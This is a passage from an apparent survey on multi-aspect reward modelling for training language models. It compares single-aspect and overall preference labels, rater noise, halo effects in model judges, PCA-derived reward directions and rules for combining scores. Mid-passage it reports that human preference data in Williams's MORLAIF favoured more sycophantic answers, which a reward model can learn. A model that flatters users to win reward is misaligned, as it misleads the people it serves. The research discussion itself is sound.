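In *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (MORLAIF), Marcus Williams replaced human raters with a language model and gave every reward at the end of the answer, so the position of rewards was not a complication. Williams had GPT-3.5-Turbo compare pairs of answers on one principle at a time, with instructions to ignore how good they were in other respects, then trained a separate preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons) for each principle.

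Williams refers to twelve principles but lists thirteen: helpfulness, ethicality, factuality, toxicity, sycophancy, empathy, relevance, context, bias, understandability, repetitiveness, detail and conciseness. Helpfulness is close to an overall judgement, so not all of the principles are narrow aspects. Williams trained models ranging from GPT-2-medium, with about 350 million parameters, to Llama-2-7B.

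The preference models generally predicted single-principle labels much more accurately than overall models predicted human preferences. For GPT-2-medium, accuracy varied by about 10 percentage points between the easiest principle and the hardest. Williams combined the principles into one score, which predicted human preferences better than a single overall model did. The combined score built on GPT-2-medium was slightly more accurate than an overall model built on Llama-2-7B, which has about twenty times as many parameters.

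Williams also trained policies against the combined scores. Crowdworkers talked with the policies and made 4,238 comparisons, in which the Llama policy trained on separate principles beat the one trained on an overall reward by a large margin. A Llama policy trained on separate principles scored by the much smaller GPT-2-medium did about as well as the overall-reward baseline. GPT-4-Turbo also preferred the policies trained on separate principles. Their advantage was largest for GPT-2-medium and shrank as the models grew, and Williams warns that the method may help less for frontier models, which are far larger than the ones tested.

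#### Predictable labels and valid labels

The accuracies on single principles measure how well a preference model predicts GPT-3.5's labels, not whether those labels are correct. If GPT-3.5 always treated the more confident answer as more factual, its factuality labels would be consistent and easy to learn, but partly wrong. The test was harder for the overall models because they had to predict human choices, which are noisier and came from a different source than their training labels.

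The improvement in predicting human preferences is better evidence, because the combined score and the overall model were evaluated on the same test. But the overall model's training labels may have been unusually noisy. For each comparison, Williams drew a principle from a constitution, a list of general principles written by Anthropic, and asked GPT-3.5 to judge by that principle. Two similar pairs could thus receive different labels just because different principles were drawn. A fixed question about overall quality might have produced a stronger overall model.

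The weighted sum also had an advantage, since Williams fitted its weights to human preferences with a logistic regression and made no such adjustment to the overall model. But that doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because five rules without fitted weights (the minimum, a softened minimum, the lower third of the scores, the median and the geometric mean) predicted human preferences about as accurately. Policies trained with the different rules also performed so similarly that chance could account for the differences. Perhaps most test pairs involved no serious trade-off, so almost any sensible rule would choose the same answer.

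To check whether the improvement came just from having more models, Williams trained a control set of twelve overall preference models to combine in the same ways. However, the written results compare the principles with a single overall model and do not include the control. The reported improvement therefore combines the effects of separating the principles and averaging more models. Removing principles one by one lowered accuracy, but that would happen under either explanation, because each removal leaves fewer aspects and fewer models.

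#### A negative weight on sycophancy

Sycophancy was the only principle to receive a negative weight. Williams concludes that the preferred answers in the human data were more sycophantic than the rejected ones. When principles overlap, a regression can give misleading signs, as may have happened with readability in the work of Go and colleagues. That explanation is less likely here because the sycophancy labels correlated only weakly with the others.

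If the human labels favour flattery, that is a bias rather than noise. With a separate score for sycophancy, a developer can set that score's weight to zero or make it negative. Williams notes that this slightly lowers accuracy on the human dataset but may bring the policy closer to what people want. A reward model can improve while its measured accuracy falls, so accuracy at predicting overall preferences can't be the only test of decomposition.

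### Raters who answered both questions

*Safe RLHF* (2023) compares human labels more directly. Crowdworkers judged the helpfulness and safety of answers from a 7-billion-parameter model separately. The researchers then collected overall preferences on the same answers, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. Two raters agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% on the overall preference. When the researchers checked a tenth of the labels themselves, they approved at least 90% of the separate labels and fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

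Under the simple model applied earlier to repeated verdicts, these agreement rates imply that a single vote matched the favoured answer about 81% of the time for helpfulness, 79% for safety and 74% for the overall preference. The single-aspect labels therefore had a modest advantage. The prompts in that round came mainly from safety datasets, where a helpful answer is often dangerous. Raters' priorities matter most when such trade-offs are common, so the advantage would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

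Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, collected separate and overall preferences on a larger scale and trained policies on each kind. With each of three base models, the policy trained on separate labels improved more over the starting model in both helpfulness and harmlessness. For one base model, it beat the starting model on harmlessness in 94.0% of comparisons, against 88.6% for the policy trained on overall labels. But the researchers trained the overall-label policies with an ordinary RLHF algorithm and the separate-label policies with one that enforces a safety constraint, so the difference may come from the algorithm.

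#### HelpSteer2: the same error on a smaller range

The evidence from HelpSteer2 suggests the opposite. Wang and colleagues report the weighted kappa for each of its five attributes, both at the start of the project and in the final dataset. Helpfulness is again a proxy for an overall judgement.

| Attribute | Kappa at the start | Kappa in the final data | Standard deviation of scores | Implied rater error |
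|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | 1.27 | 0.58 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 1.27 | 0.58 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

Initially, raters agreed about as well on correctness as on helpfulness, and considerably less on coherence, complexity and verbosity. The first column gives the fairer comparison because the researchers later discarded answers whose helpfulness ratings were far apart, which favours helpfulness in the final data.

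The last column is an estimate of the standard deviation of a single rater's error, in points on the scale. With quadratic weights, 1 − κ is approximately the variance of raters' errors divided by the variance of all the scores, so the error is

standard deviation of scores × √(1 − κ).

Raters were off by about half a point on every attribute, and by slightly less on the three with low kappas. Agreement on those three was low mainly because the answers differed so little. The average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4, and an error of half a point can easily hide the difference between two nearly perfect answers.

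So whether a single aspect is less noisy depends on how noise is measured. The coherence ratings contain slightly less error when measured in rating points, but much more relative to the differences a reward model has to learn. Developers often divide each score by its standard deviation before adding it, to put aspects on a common scale. Doing so here would magnify the error in coherence along with the real differences.

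The HelpSteer2 raters found coherence hard to score consistently, but leaving it out would ignore an aspect that raters apparently consider about as often as correctness when they choose between answers. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues searched raters' written reasons for words associated with each attribute and found words for coherence in 49.5% of the reasons and for correctness in 49.4%.

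Some aspects are matters of intuition. Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *AlignDiff*, asked people to compare videos of simulated robots on speed, stride and "humanness". A computer could measure speed, but the researchers say that only human intuition can judge humanness. Asking about humanness separately prevents raters from weighing it against speed, but they may still disagree about what looks human.

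### Shared perceptions, different priorities

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) tests the idea behind decomposition directly. It divides a judgement into perception, or how a judge thinks two answers differ on each attribute, and prioritisation, or how much each attribute counts. Twenty-one language models compared 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes. In a smaller study, seven people judged 23 cases.

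| Judges and cases | Agreement on the overall verdict | Agreement on attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 21 language models, all pairs | 74.0% | 88.2% |
| 21 language models, pairs chosen for overall disagreement | 49.8% | 84.3% |
| Seven people, all 23 cases | 62.1% | 92.3% |
| Seven people, 21 cases chosen because models disagreed | 57.6% | 92.8% |

The first row is the most informative, because choosing pairs on which judges disagree overall guarantees low overall agreement. The human study covers only 55 case-attribute combinations, with two or three attributes per case. It suggests that people can agree on how answers differ while disagreeing about which is better, but it is too small and selective to show how often this happens.

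Model judges also seem to have stable priorities that differ from one judge to another. Cao and colleagues estimated how much weight each judge gave to each attribute. Estimates from different halves of the same judge's data agreed closely (reliability of 0.91 to 0.99), but the average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.61. Even when two judges shared at least 20 clear attribute verdicts and none conflicted, they chose different winners in 14.5% of cases.

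The average is high, but agreement is much lower on some of the most important attributes. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on harmfulness 91.5% of the time, but only 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct and 64.2% on factual accuracy. Chance agreement is about 50% for an attribute with two possible verdicts. Asking a narrower question won't by itself make judges agree if they can't tell which answer is correct.

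The answer to an easy question may also be of little use to a developer. Almost everyone can agree on which of two answers is longer, but that doesn't establish which is better. In one of the paper's examples, all 19 judges thought the same workout plan was more specific, and all those with a consistent view thought the other plan was more insightful, but the 19 still split 8 to 11 on which was better. High agreement on attributes is useful only if the attributes, with suitable weights, predict the judgement the developer cares about.

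#### Learning weights from a few labels

Cao and colleagues tested this by keeping each judge model's attribute verdicts fixed and fitting new weights to reference labels separately for each of 17 data sources. Across the 21 judges, average agreement with held-out reference labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. For four judges, they also compared this method with fine-tuning the judge itself on the overall labels.

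| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 63.8% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Fine-tuned, 256 labels per source | 65.7% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 64.8% |
| New weights, 256 labels per source | 67.8% | 70.8% | 72.5% | 70.2% |
| Fine-tuned, all labels | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.7% | 68.5% |
| New weights, all labels | 69.5% | 71.6% | 74.3% | 72.0% |

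The new weights did better than fine-tuning for every judge when there were few labels, but fine-tuning did better for three of the four judges when all the labels were used. This is what one would expect if attribute scores reduce training noise but also limit flexibility, since the 87 weights can only capture preferences that can be expressed as a weighted sum of the attributes.

The advantage with few labels is good evidence for decomposition on models much closer to the current frontier than GPT-2 or T5. But the method needs 174 model calls for each pair, one for each attribute in each order of the two answers, whereas an overall verdict needs one or two. Some of the gain could therefore come from combining many judgements, and an ensemble of overall judges might also provide that gain. Cao and colleagues measured agreement with labels and did not train policies.

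### When wrong weights cost more than noise

Even if each aspect score is less noisy, the total can be worse if the developer combines the scores with the wrong weights. Take the earlier pair in which answer A leads B by 2 points on accuracy and trails it by 2 on concision. If the right weights are 0.7 and 0.3, A's true overall lead is

0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8.

A developer has two aspect models that estimate these gaps with independent errors of variance 1. If the developer weights them equally, the estimated lead will average 0. Its expected squared error is

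(0 − 0.8)² + 0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 1 = 0.64 + 0.50 = 1.14.

The wrong weights contribute 0.64 to the squared error, and noise contributes 0.50. An unbiased overall reward model would have a smaller squared error if its variance were below 1.14, even if it were noisier than either aspect model.

Squared error understates the problem. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance of ranking A above B is as follows.

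| Reward | Error from weights | Noise variance | Total | Ranks A first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aspects, equal weights | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1.14 | 50% |
| Two aspects, right weights | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 85% |
| Unbiased overall model | 0 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 77% |

The equally weighted aspects do no better than chance, although their squared error is the same as the overall model's. More labels would not help, because they would reduce the noise but the estimate would still average out to a tie. With the right weights, the aspect models clearly do best.

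For two aspects whose weights add up to 1, the error from wrong weights is

(error in the first weight × difference between the two gaps)².

In this example, it is (0.2 × 4)² = 0.64. It would be zero if A led by 2 on both aspects. Wrong weights therefore do damage on pairs where the answers have opposite strengths and raters' priorities differ, which are also the pairs where decomposition is most attractive. On these pairs, decomposition replaces some of the raters' noise with a possible bias from the developer's weights.

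The developer doesn't need perfect weights. Equal weights give a smaller squared error than an unbiased overall model with an error variance of 1, as long as the right weight on accuracy is between about 0.32 and 0.68. The developer can also estimate the weights from overall preferences, as Williams and Cao et al. did. A few hundred noisy preferences may be enough to estimate a handful of weights, though not to train a reward model. But if the best weights vary from prompt to prompt, a fixed set will be wrong for some prompts.

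Dividing a fixed number of labels between the two aspects makes the total less precise, as in the earlier example with 200 votes. Each aspect's variance doubles, so the noise variance of the correctly weighted total rises from 0.58 to 1.16. An overall model trained on all the labels, with the same noise per label, has a noise variance of 1. To match it, the aspect labels would need about 14% less noise variance than the overall labels. Decomposition compares more favorably if raters can judge both aspects in little more time than one overall judgment takes.

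### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A fair test would randomly assign raters from one pool to different questions about the same pairs of answers. All of them would use the same response scale, each group would have the same total working time, and the researchers would keep every vote. For five aspects, the groups could be:

| Group | Raters' task | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | Choose the better answer | Five trained on the overall choice |
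| Separate aspects | Choose the better answer on one aspect, with different raters for each | One for each of the five aspects |
| Checklist | Consider all five aspects, then choose the better answer overall | Five trained on the overall choice |

The overall group and the separate-aspects group both have five reward models, so a difference between them could not come from the number of models alone. The checklist group tests whether having raters think about the aspects before giving one verdict is enough. Each aspect has different raters, so a rater's opinion on one aspect can't influence the labels for another.

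The aspect scores also need weights. The researchers could fit these to a separate set of overall choices, but they would have to add the same choices to the training data of the other two groups. Otherwise the aspect models would have information that the overall models lacked. All rewards should be given at the end of the answer, so that the benefit of placing rewards within the text isn't mistaken for a benefit of separating aspects.

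The researchers should then measure labels and reward models separately. For the labels, they would compare chance-corrected agreement between raters and have some raters judge the same pairs again after a few days. For the reward models, they would repeat the training with new samples of labels and measure how much the combined score for the same pair changes. They would also test whether the combined score predicts the overall choice of a new, large panel on unfamiliar pairs, and report results separately for pairs that involve a trade-off. They could also train policies on each reward and have another panel compare their answers. Repeating this at several model sizes would show whether the benefit keeps shrinking as models grow, as it did in Williams's experiments.

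## Do the aspects measure different things?

The experiment proposed above gives each aspect its own raters, which guards against the halo effect, where a general opinion of something influences the ratings of its separate qualities. A rater who likes an answer may mark it as accurate, clear and relevant without checking any of the three. Scores produced that way are one overall judgement recorded several times, so splitting the feedback into aspects adds work but no information.

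*Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) treats discriminant validity as a necessary condition for a framework to have several dimensions. Discriminant validity is evidence that the dimensions measure things that do not overlap. An obvious check is how strongly the scores correlate, but a high correlation does not prove a halo effect, because good answers are often good in several ways. A capable model's answers tend to be both more accurate and clearer than a weak model's. Scores can also correlate because the definitions overlap. If the instructions for "helpfulness" mention correctness, a false statement should lower both the helpfulness and truthfulness scores.

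### What correlated scores are worth

If four aspect scores each have a variance of 1 and every pair correlates at 0.8, they are worth 4/(1 + 3 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent scores by the earlier ensemble formula. If a developer treats them as four measures of one quality and the correlation comes from shared error, such as a halo effect, averaging them removes only 15% of the error variance.

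The correlation could also come from true quality, with independent errors making up the rest of each score's variance. Averaging the scores would then raise the share of variance due to true quality from 80% to 94%. But asking the overall question four times might have done the same, so the separate aspects would still have contributed little.

The separate aspects can add information only through the remaining 0.2 of each score's variance, and some of that is noise. If random error accounts for 0.15, only 0.05 is left for real differences between the aspects. The choice of weights also matters less, since a total that puts 0.7 on one aspect and 0.1 on each of the others correlates at 0.97 with the plain average. If MORLAIF's principles overlapped in this way, that would help explain why Williams's different rules for combining them performed so similarly.

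### Why Apertus kept only helpfulness

*Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of using preferences to train Apertus 1.5, a family of open language models from Swiss research institutions. For answers collected in advance, a judge model rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness, with a separate prompt for each aspect, and the developers used the average. For training on new answers from the model itself, they wanted to know whether scoring one aspect would be enough.

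They took 60,829 prompts, each with answers from a pool of 30 models that the same judge had rated on all four aspects. The raw correlations between aspects ran from 0.75 to 0.85. However, a difficult prompt lowers all four scores and a strong model raises them, so the researchers removed both effects from each aspect:

adjusted score = score − prompt's average − model's average + overall average.

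For example, an answer might have an honesty score of 4, where the prompt averages 3, the model averages 4.5 and all answers average 3.5. Its adjusted score is 0, so it is as honest as expected from that model on that prompt. The adjusted scores still correlated strongly.

| | Honesty | Instruction following | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.710 | 0.748 | 0.644 |
| Honesty | | 0.680 | 0.745 |
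| Instruction following | | | 0.641 |

Xu and colleagues concluded that scoring one aspect was a safe simplification, but the adjustment doesn't show why the aspects correlate. A model may write an unusually good answer to a particular prompt, and that answer then deserves high scores on every aspect. The instructions also overlap, since the helpfulness prompt stresses correctness and warns against fabrication, much as the truthfulness prompt does. Although the judge never saw its other scores, it may have based each one on the same general impression of the answer.

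It is also debatable whether correlations of about 0.7 are high enough. If the four adjusted scores vary equally, helpfulness alone correlates at 0.88 with their average. If the scores are also normally distributed, the two would rank about 84% of answer pairs the same way. The adjusted scores are the relevant ones because this kind of training compares several answers from one model to one prompt.

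The researchers then tested, on three benchmarks, how often the better answer scored higher on each aspect. The last two rows show results on subsets of these benchmarks.

| Test | Helpfulness | Honesty | Instruction following | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 77.5% | 75.4% | 75.7% | 76.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 76.1% | 76.0% | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| RM-Bench | 79.3% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 81.6% |
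| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 67.9% | 74.6% | 71.5% | 80.4% |
| RewardBench 2, staying on topic | 87.5% | 79.2% | 86.9% | 76.2% |

The overall results are close, but the subset results differ widely. Truthfulness scores 12.5 points higher than helpfulness on the hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more impressive style, and 11.3 points lower on staying on topic. Aspects can evidently correlate strongly across ordinary answers and still lead to different choices on particular kinds of pairs.

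Truthfulness had a slightly higher average over the three benchmarks, but the developers chose helpfulness because truthfulness correlated least with the other aspects and so represented them least well. That choice makes sense if the aim is to replace the four-aspect average, but the least correlated aspect is the most promising one for adding information to a helpfulness score. The researchers tested each aspect only on its own, so the benchmarks do not show how the average of all four would have performed.

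They also tried a newer and smaller judge, Qwen3.6-27B, which scored 80.9% on the hard pairs when judging only helpfulness. Using a better judge recovered about as much accuracy on these pairs as adding a separate question about truthfulness had.

### One aspect per prompt

Asking a language model to score every aspect in a single output can create correlation that has nothing to do with the answers, because each score it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 rate summaries of news articles on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order. A summary can be coherent, meaning that its sentences fit together well, without being consistent, meaning that it agrees with the article. But GPT-4's scores for these two aspects correlated at 0.979, compared with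 0.315 for human experts' scores.

The researchers call this an anchoring effect, in which later scores shift towards earlier ones. The figures cover only one pair of aspects, and the experts rated most summaries 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, which tends to lower a correlation. But a second test, with GPT-3.5, also suggests that earlier scores interfere with later ones. The rank correlation between the model's coherence scores and the experts' was 0.400 when the model scored coherence first and 0.368 when it scored coherence last.

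An earlier experiment in *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) had GPT-4 judge deliberately flawed answers to 40 questions. It compared a single prompt covering accuracy, helpfulness and language with a separate prompt for each. GPT-4's verdicts were then turned into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The ratings below are for accuracy alone.

| Type of answer | One prompt for all aspects | Separate prompts |
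|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 1146 | 1158 |
| Longer, with one minor factual error | 1221 | 1120 |
| Longer and correct, with language mistakes | 1178 | 1139 |

With the single prompt, GPT-4 rated the longer answers as more accurate than the short correct ones, even when the longer answers contained a factual error. With separate prompts, it rated the short correct answers as more accurate. Crowd workers, who judged all three aspects on one page, barely distinguished true answers from false ones. They gave short correct answers an accuracy rating of 963 and short answers with several major errors a rating of 955.

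Separate prompts are now common practice. For instance, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives judge models one criterion at a time by default to avoid halo effects. This requires a separate call for every aspect or, with people, a separate rater who has to read the whole answer. Separate prompts stop one score from influencing the next, but Apertus's judge used them and its scores still correlated at about 0.7.

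### Measuring halo in essay marks

Essay marking allows a closer look at the halo effect because examiners have long given separate marks for separate criteria. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 977 Portuguese essays on five criteria, with each model giving all five marks in one output. He fixed his hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data.

The raw marks on different criteria correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, but Sunkavalli notes that this alone is not evidence of halo, since strong writers do well on most criteria. He therefore fitted a statistical model that predicts each mark from estimates of how good the essay is, how severe the judge is and how hard the criterion is. A judge shows residual halo if, when they mark an essay higher than predicted on one criterion, they also tend to mark it higher than predicted on the others. The correlation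 between these prediction errors averaged 0.264 across the 12 judges.

Sunkavalli calculated the same statistic for trained human raters of two sets of English essays. The language models appeared to show more halo than the human raters, but the two groups had marked different essays, in different languages and on different criteria. He therefore also had 11 of the models mark the English essays on the human raters' criteria, and analysed people and models together.

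| Comparison | Language models | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Different essays, separate analyses | 0.15 to 0.49 | 0.00 to 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other |
| First English set, joint analysis | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second English set, joint analysis | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On the same essays, the models generally showed less halo than the people. But the human raters' halo figures had also risen sharply, even though their marks were the same as before. This is probably because 11 models outweigh two people in the joint estimate of each essay's quality, so an opinion that only the people share counts as error on every criterion. By the same reasoning, a mistaken impression shared by all the judges would become part of that estimate and not count as halo. Sunkavalli considers the comparison with humans unresolved.

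His test of a remedy is easier to interpret because it kept the judges and essays the same. When six of the cheaper models marked each criterion in a separate call, their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models showed a decrease. This test was not part of the original plan, but its result agrees with the experiments on GPT-4.

### When the overall score predicts the aspect better

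*Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026), a study of English learners' essays, raises a more awkward problem for single-aspect scores. Eighty trained raters had each marked the same 140 essays, first overall and then on ten aspects. The researchers selected 12 consistent raters and combined their marks into a reference score for each aspect. They then picked one of the 12 at random for each essay and checked which of that rater's marks followed the reference more closely. They made the same comparison for GPT-4.1's marks. The figures are rank correlations with each aspect's reference score.

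| Aspect | Rater's aspect mark | Rater's overall mark | GPT-4.1's aspect mark | GPT-4.1's overall mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.737 | 0.763 | 0.848 | 0.927 |
| Logicality | 0.723 | 0.762 | 0.810 | 0.921 |
| Willingness to communicate | 0.696 | 0.750 | 0.340 | 0.910 |

The rater's overall mark was a slightly better measure of how logical an essay was than the rater's mark for logic. The advantage was large with GPT-4.1, but with two other language models it appeared only for willingness to communicate.

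The result makes sense because the reference scores differ so little. The overall reference score correlated at 0.976 to 0.993 with these three aspects, so any good measure of overall quality was also a good measure of each aspect. Raters also agreed more on the overall mark (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.58) than on any aspect (0.41 to 0.54), and a less noisy measure of nearly the same thing will usually be more accurate.

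It is unclear how much of this similarity came from the essays themselves. The raters gave their overall mark first, which could have influenced their other marks, and averaging across 12 raters does not remove a bias they share.

To separate individual aspects from overall quality, Bannò and colleagues compared each aspect's mark with the same essay's average across all ten aspects. An aspect counted as a weakness if its mark was unusually far below that average, and as a strength if it was unusually far above. A judge who gives every aspect the same mark, based on one overall impression, cannot identify either. The judges were scored on a combination of precision and recall that gives more weight to precision. Flagging every aspect would score about 12. A single human rater averaged 31 for weaknesses and 35 for strengths, and GPT-4.1 averaged 34 and 32. These scores use the most favourable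 cut-off for each judge, but they suggest that aspect marks contain some information beyond the overall impression.

Ratings of chatbots also suggest that the aspects overlap. In the PRISM dataset, people rated answers from 21 models and described how well their favourite answers did on seven attributes, such as factuality and creativity. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, averaged these attribute ratings for each model and found that models with a high average on one attribute usually had high averages on the others.

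Even so, people who cared more about an attribute gave higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on it. The average effect was 0.93, or about one point on a 100-point scale. When the researchers matched each priority with the wrong attribute, the effect was −0.06. After they removed what all seven attributes had in common, an effect of 0.29 remained, with a standard error of 0.08. A halo effect within one person's ratings cannot explain this, because the priorities and the descriptions of the models came from different people. The attributes seem to differ in ways that people care about, but the differences are small compared with what they share.

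Some of the overlap between aspects may be superficial. Chen and colleagues found that people perceived longer answers as both more factual and more varied in viewpoint, and answers with lists and headings as both more helpful and more creative. Longer answers may contain more facts, but a single visible feature such as length could also raise several aspect scores.

### Finding the aspects in the data

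A developer can derive uncorrelated aspects from the data instead of choosing aspects and hoping they are distinct. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the measurements vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. If accuracy and clarity scores have equal variance and correlate at 0.8, the first component is their sum, which accounts for 90% of the variance, and the second is their difference, which accounts for the other 10%.

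Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, use this method to build what they call decomposed reward models. They need only overall preferences, and proceed as follows:

1. They run the chosen and rejected answers from about 550,000 pairs through a frozen language model or reward model, which represents each answer as a list of numbers. The smaller of their two main models produces 2,048 numbers per answer.
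2. For each pair, they subtract the rejected answer's numbers from the chosen answer's.
3. They apply PCA to these differences. Each resulting direction is a list of weights, which gives any answer a score when multiplied by the answer's numbers and summed.

PCA doesn't determine which end of a direction is better, so the researchers consider each direction and its reverse. To fit the scores to a particular user or attribute, they calculate each direction's Bradley–Terry loss on a few relevant comparisons and weight the direction in proportion to e^(−loss). A direction with a loss of 0.29 gets about 1.5 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.69, which is the loss from treating every pair as a tie.

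They tested 100 directions on RewardBench and on RPR, a test of preferences for attributes such as humour and scientific rigour. To set the weights for each category, they used 15 comparisons on RewardBench and five on RPR. The table also shows randomly drawn directions, which they weighted in the same way.

| Reward | RPR, 2B model | RPR, 8B model | RewardBench, 2B model | RewardBench, 8B model |
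|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained overall score | 71.4% | 84.4% | 73.3% | 87.1% |
| Random directions, uniform | 84.8% | 82.3% | 78.7% | 85.7% |
| Random directions, Gaussian | 77.1% | 87.5% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Principal components | 90.0% | 93.1% | 81.4% | 88.5% |

The principal components did best in every column. The random directions are a better baseline than the overall score, which did not use the extra comparisons. On RPR with the smaller model, the principal components gained 18.6 points over the overall score, and the better random set gained 13.4. Much of the benefit there therefore came from fitting many scores to the attribute being tested, and less from how the researchers found the directions.

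Some directions did match recognisable attributes. With the smaller model, one direction picked the right answer in 96.4% of the comparisons about humour, against 69.0% for the overall score. The researchers chose the best of 100 directions on the test itself, which inflates the result, but the best of 100 random guessers would reach only about 64% on a test of that size. The same direction also tied for the best result on user-friendliness, so calling it the humour score would be misleading. The weights fitted for humour and for storytelling correlated at about 0.87, so the attributes people care about can still overlap even when the directions are uncorrelated.

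#### Directions without names

A direction without a name lacks much of the advantage of separate scores. The developer cannot turn it into a question for raters, so they cannot check its scores or supply more labels for it. In the example with accuracy and clarity, the second component is accuracy minus clarity, which is high for a muddled but accurate answer and low for a clear falsehood. It isn't obvious what weight a developer should give this component.

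Correcting a bias is also harder with principal components. ArmoRM's developers could subtract the effect of length because they had a score for verbosity. A developer using principal components would first have to find which directions respond to length, and the effect may be spread over dozens of them. Luo and colleagues did not examine their directions one by one, and they warn that some may capture harmful preferences.

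PCA also ranks directions by how much answers vary along them, which may not match how much those directions matter. If only one answer in a thousand contains dangerous instructions, that feature adds little to the total variation and could easily fall outside the first 100 directions. A developer who asks specifically about safety gets a score for it, however rare the problem is.

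## What is lost when separate rewards are added together

A developer who scores each aspect separately still has to combine the scores into one number to train the policy. Even if each score measures its aspect reasonably well, the total may be a poor training signal. Adding scores can give some aspects more influence than the developer intended, and very different answers can get the same total.

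### The widest spread counts most

A reward influences the policy only through the differences between answers, so when rewards are added together, each one's influence is in effect its weight multiplied by its standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used a correctness reward that ran from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1 to train models to call software tools. Suppose that correctness has a standard deviation of 1.5, format has one of 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. Correctness then supplies 90% of the variance of the total, which correlates at 0.95 with correctness and only 0.32 with format, although both rewards have a weight of 1.

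*MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that GRPO has this bias towards high-variance rewards and corrects it by rescaling each reward according to its variance. This rescaling can magnify noise, as it would with HelpSteer2's coherence ratings. Random disagreement among raters narrows the spread of Bradley–Terry scores, so an aspect with noisy labels tends to have less influence on a raw sum, and rescaling restores that influence.

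### Rules for combining scores

Rescaling determines how much each aspect counts. The developer must also decide whether a high score on one aspect can make up for a low score on another. In the table, rᵢ is an answer's score on aspect i and wᵢ is that aspect's weight.

| Rule | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Σ wᵢrᵢ | Aspects trade off at a fixed rate, however low one of them falls |
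| Minimum | min rᵢ | Scores share a scale, and only the weakest aspect matters |
| Weighted geometric mean | Π rᵢ^wᵢ, with weights that add up to 1 | Scores are positive, and proportional changes are what count |
| Log-sigmoid sum | Σ log σ(rᵢ − referenceᵢ) | An answer must be good on every aspect, and judgements of the aspects are independent |
| Constraint | Maximise average reward while average cost ≤ τ | The developer can name an acceptable average cost |

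*Projection Optimization* (2025) treats the sum and the minimum as members of one family, (Σ wᵢrᵢ^p)^(1/p). Setting p to 1 gives the weighted sum, and lowering it puts more emphasis on low scores until, at minus infinity, only the lowest counts. The geometric mean is the limit as p approaches 0. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) justifies a similar family with axioms from social choice theory, though for combining different people's rewards. The axioms support the family as a whole, so someone still has to choose p.

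Sparrow's developers used a geometric mean of rule probabilities, which are positive by construction. Scores that can be zero or negative need to be adjusted first. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which trains a model to rank lists of items, rescales each score to run from 0 to 1 within a group and then raises the lowest values to a small positive floor. Without the floor, a single score of 0 would make the whole reward 0. The size of the floor also affects the reward. With two equally weighted scores of 1 and 0, a floor of 0.01 gives a reward of 0.1, while a floor of 0.1 gives 0.32.

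#### The log-sigmoid transform

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call an answer good on an aspect if raters would prefer it to a reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r is the answer's reward on that aspect and r_ref is the reference answer's. If the judgements on different aspects are independent for a given prompt and answer, the probability that the answer is good on all of them is the product of these probabilities. They derive their rule, the log-sigmoid sum, by taking the logarithm of that product.

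Answers A and B below come from their example, and C is added for comparison. The raw scores are measured from the reference.

| Answer | Chance of beating the reference on each aspect | Sum of raw scores | Chance of beating it on both | Log-sigmoid sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% and 90% | 4.39 | 81% | −0.21 |
| B | 99% and 45% | 4.39 | 45% | −0.81 |
| C | 80% and 80% | 2.77 | 64% | −0.45 |

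The raw sum ranks A and B equally, with C well behind. The log-sigmoid sum ranks A first, then C, then B, as would the minimum or the geometric mean of the probabilities.

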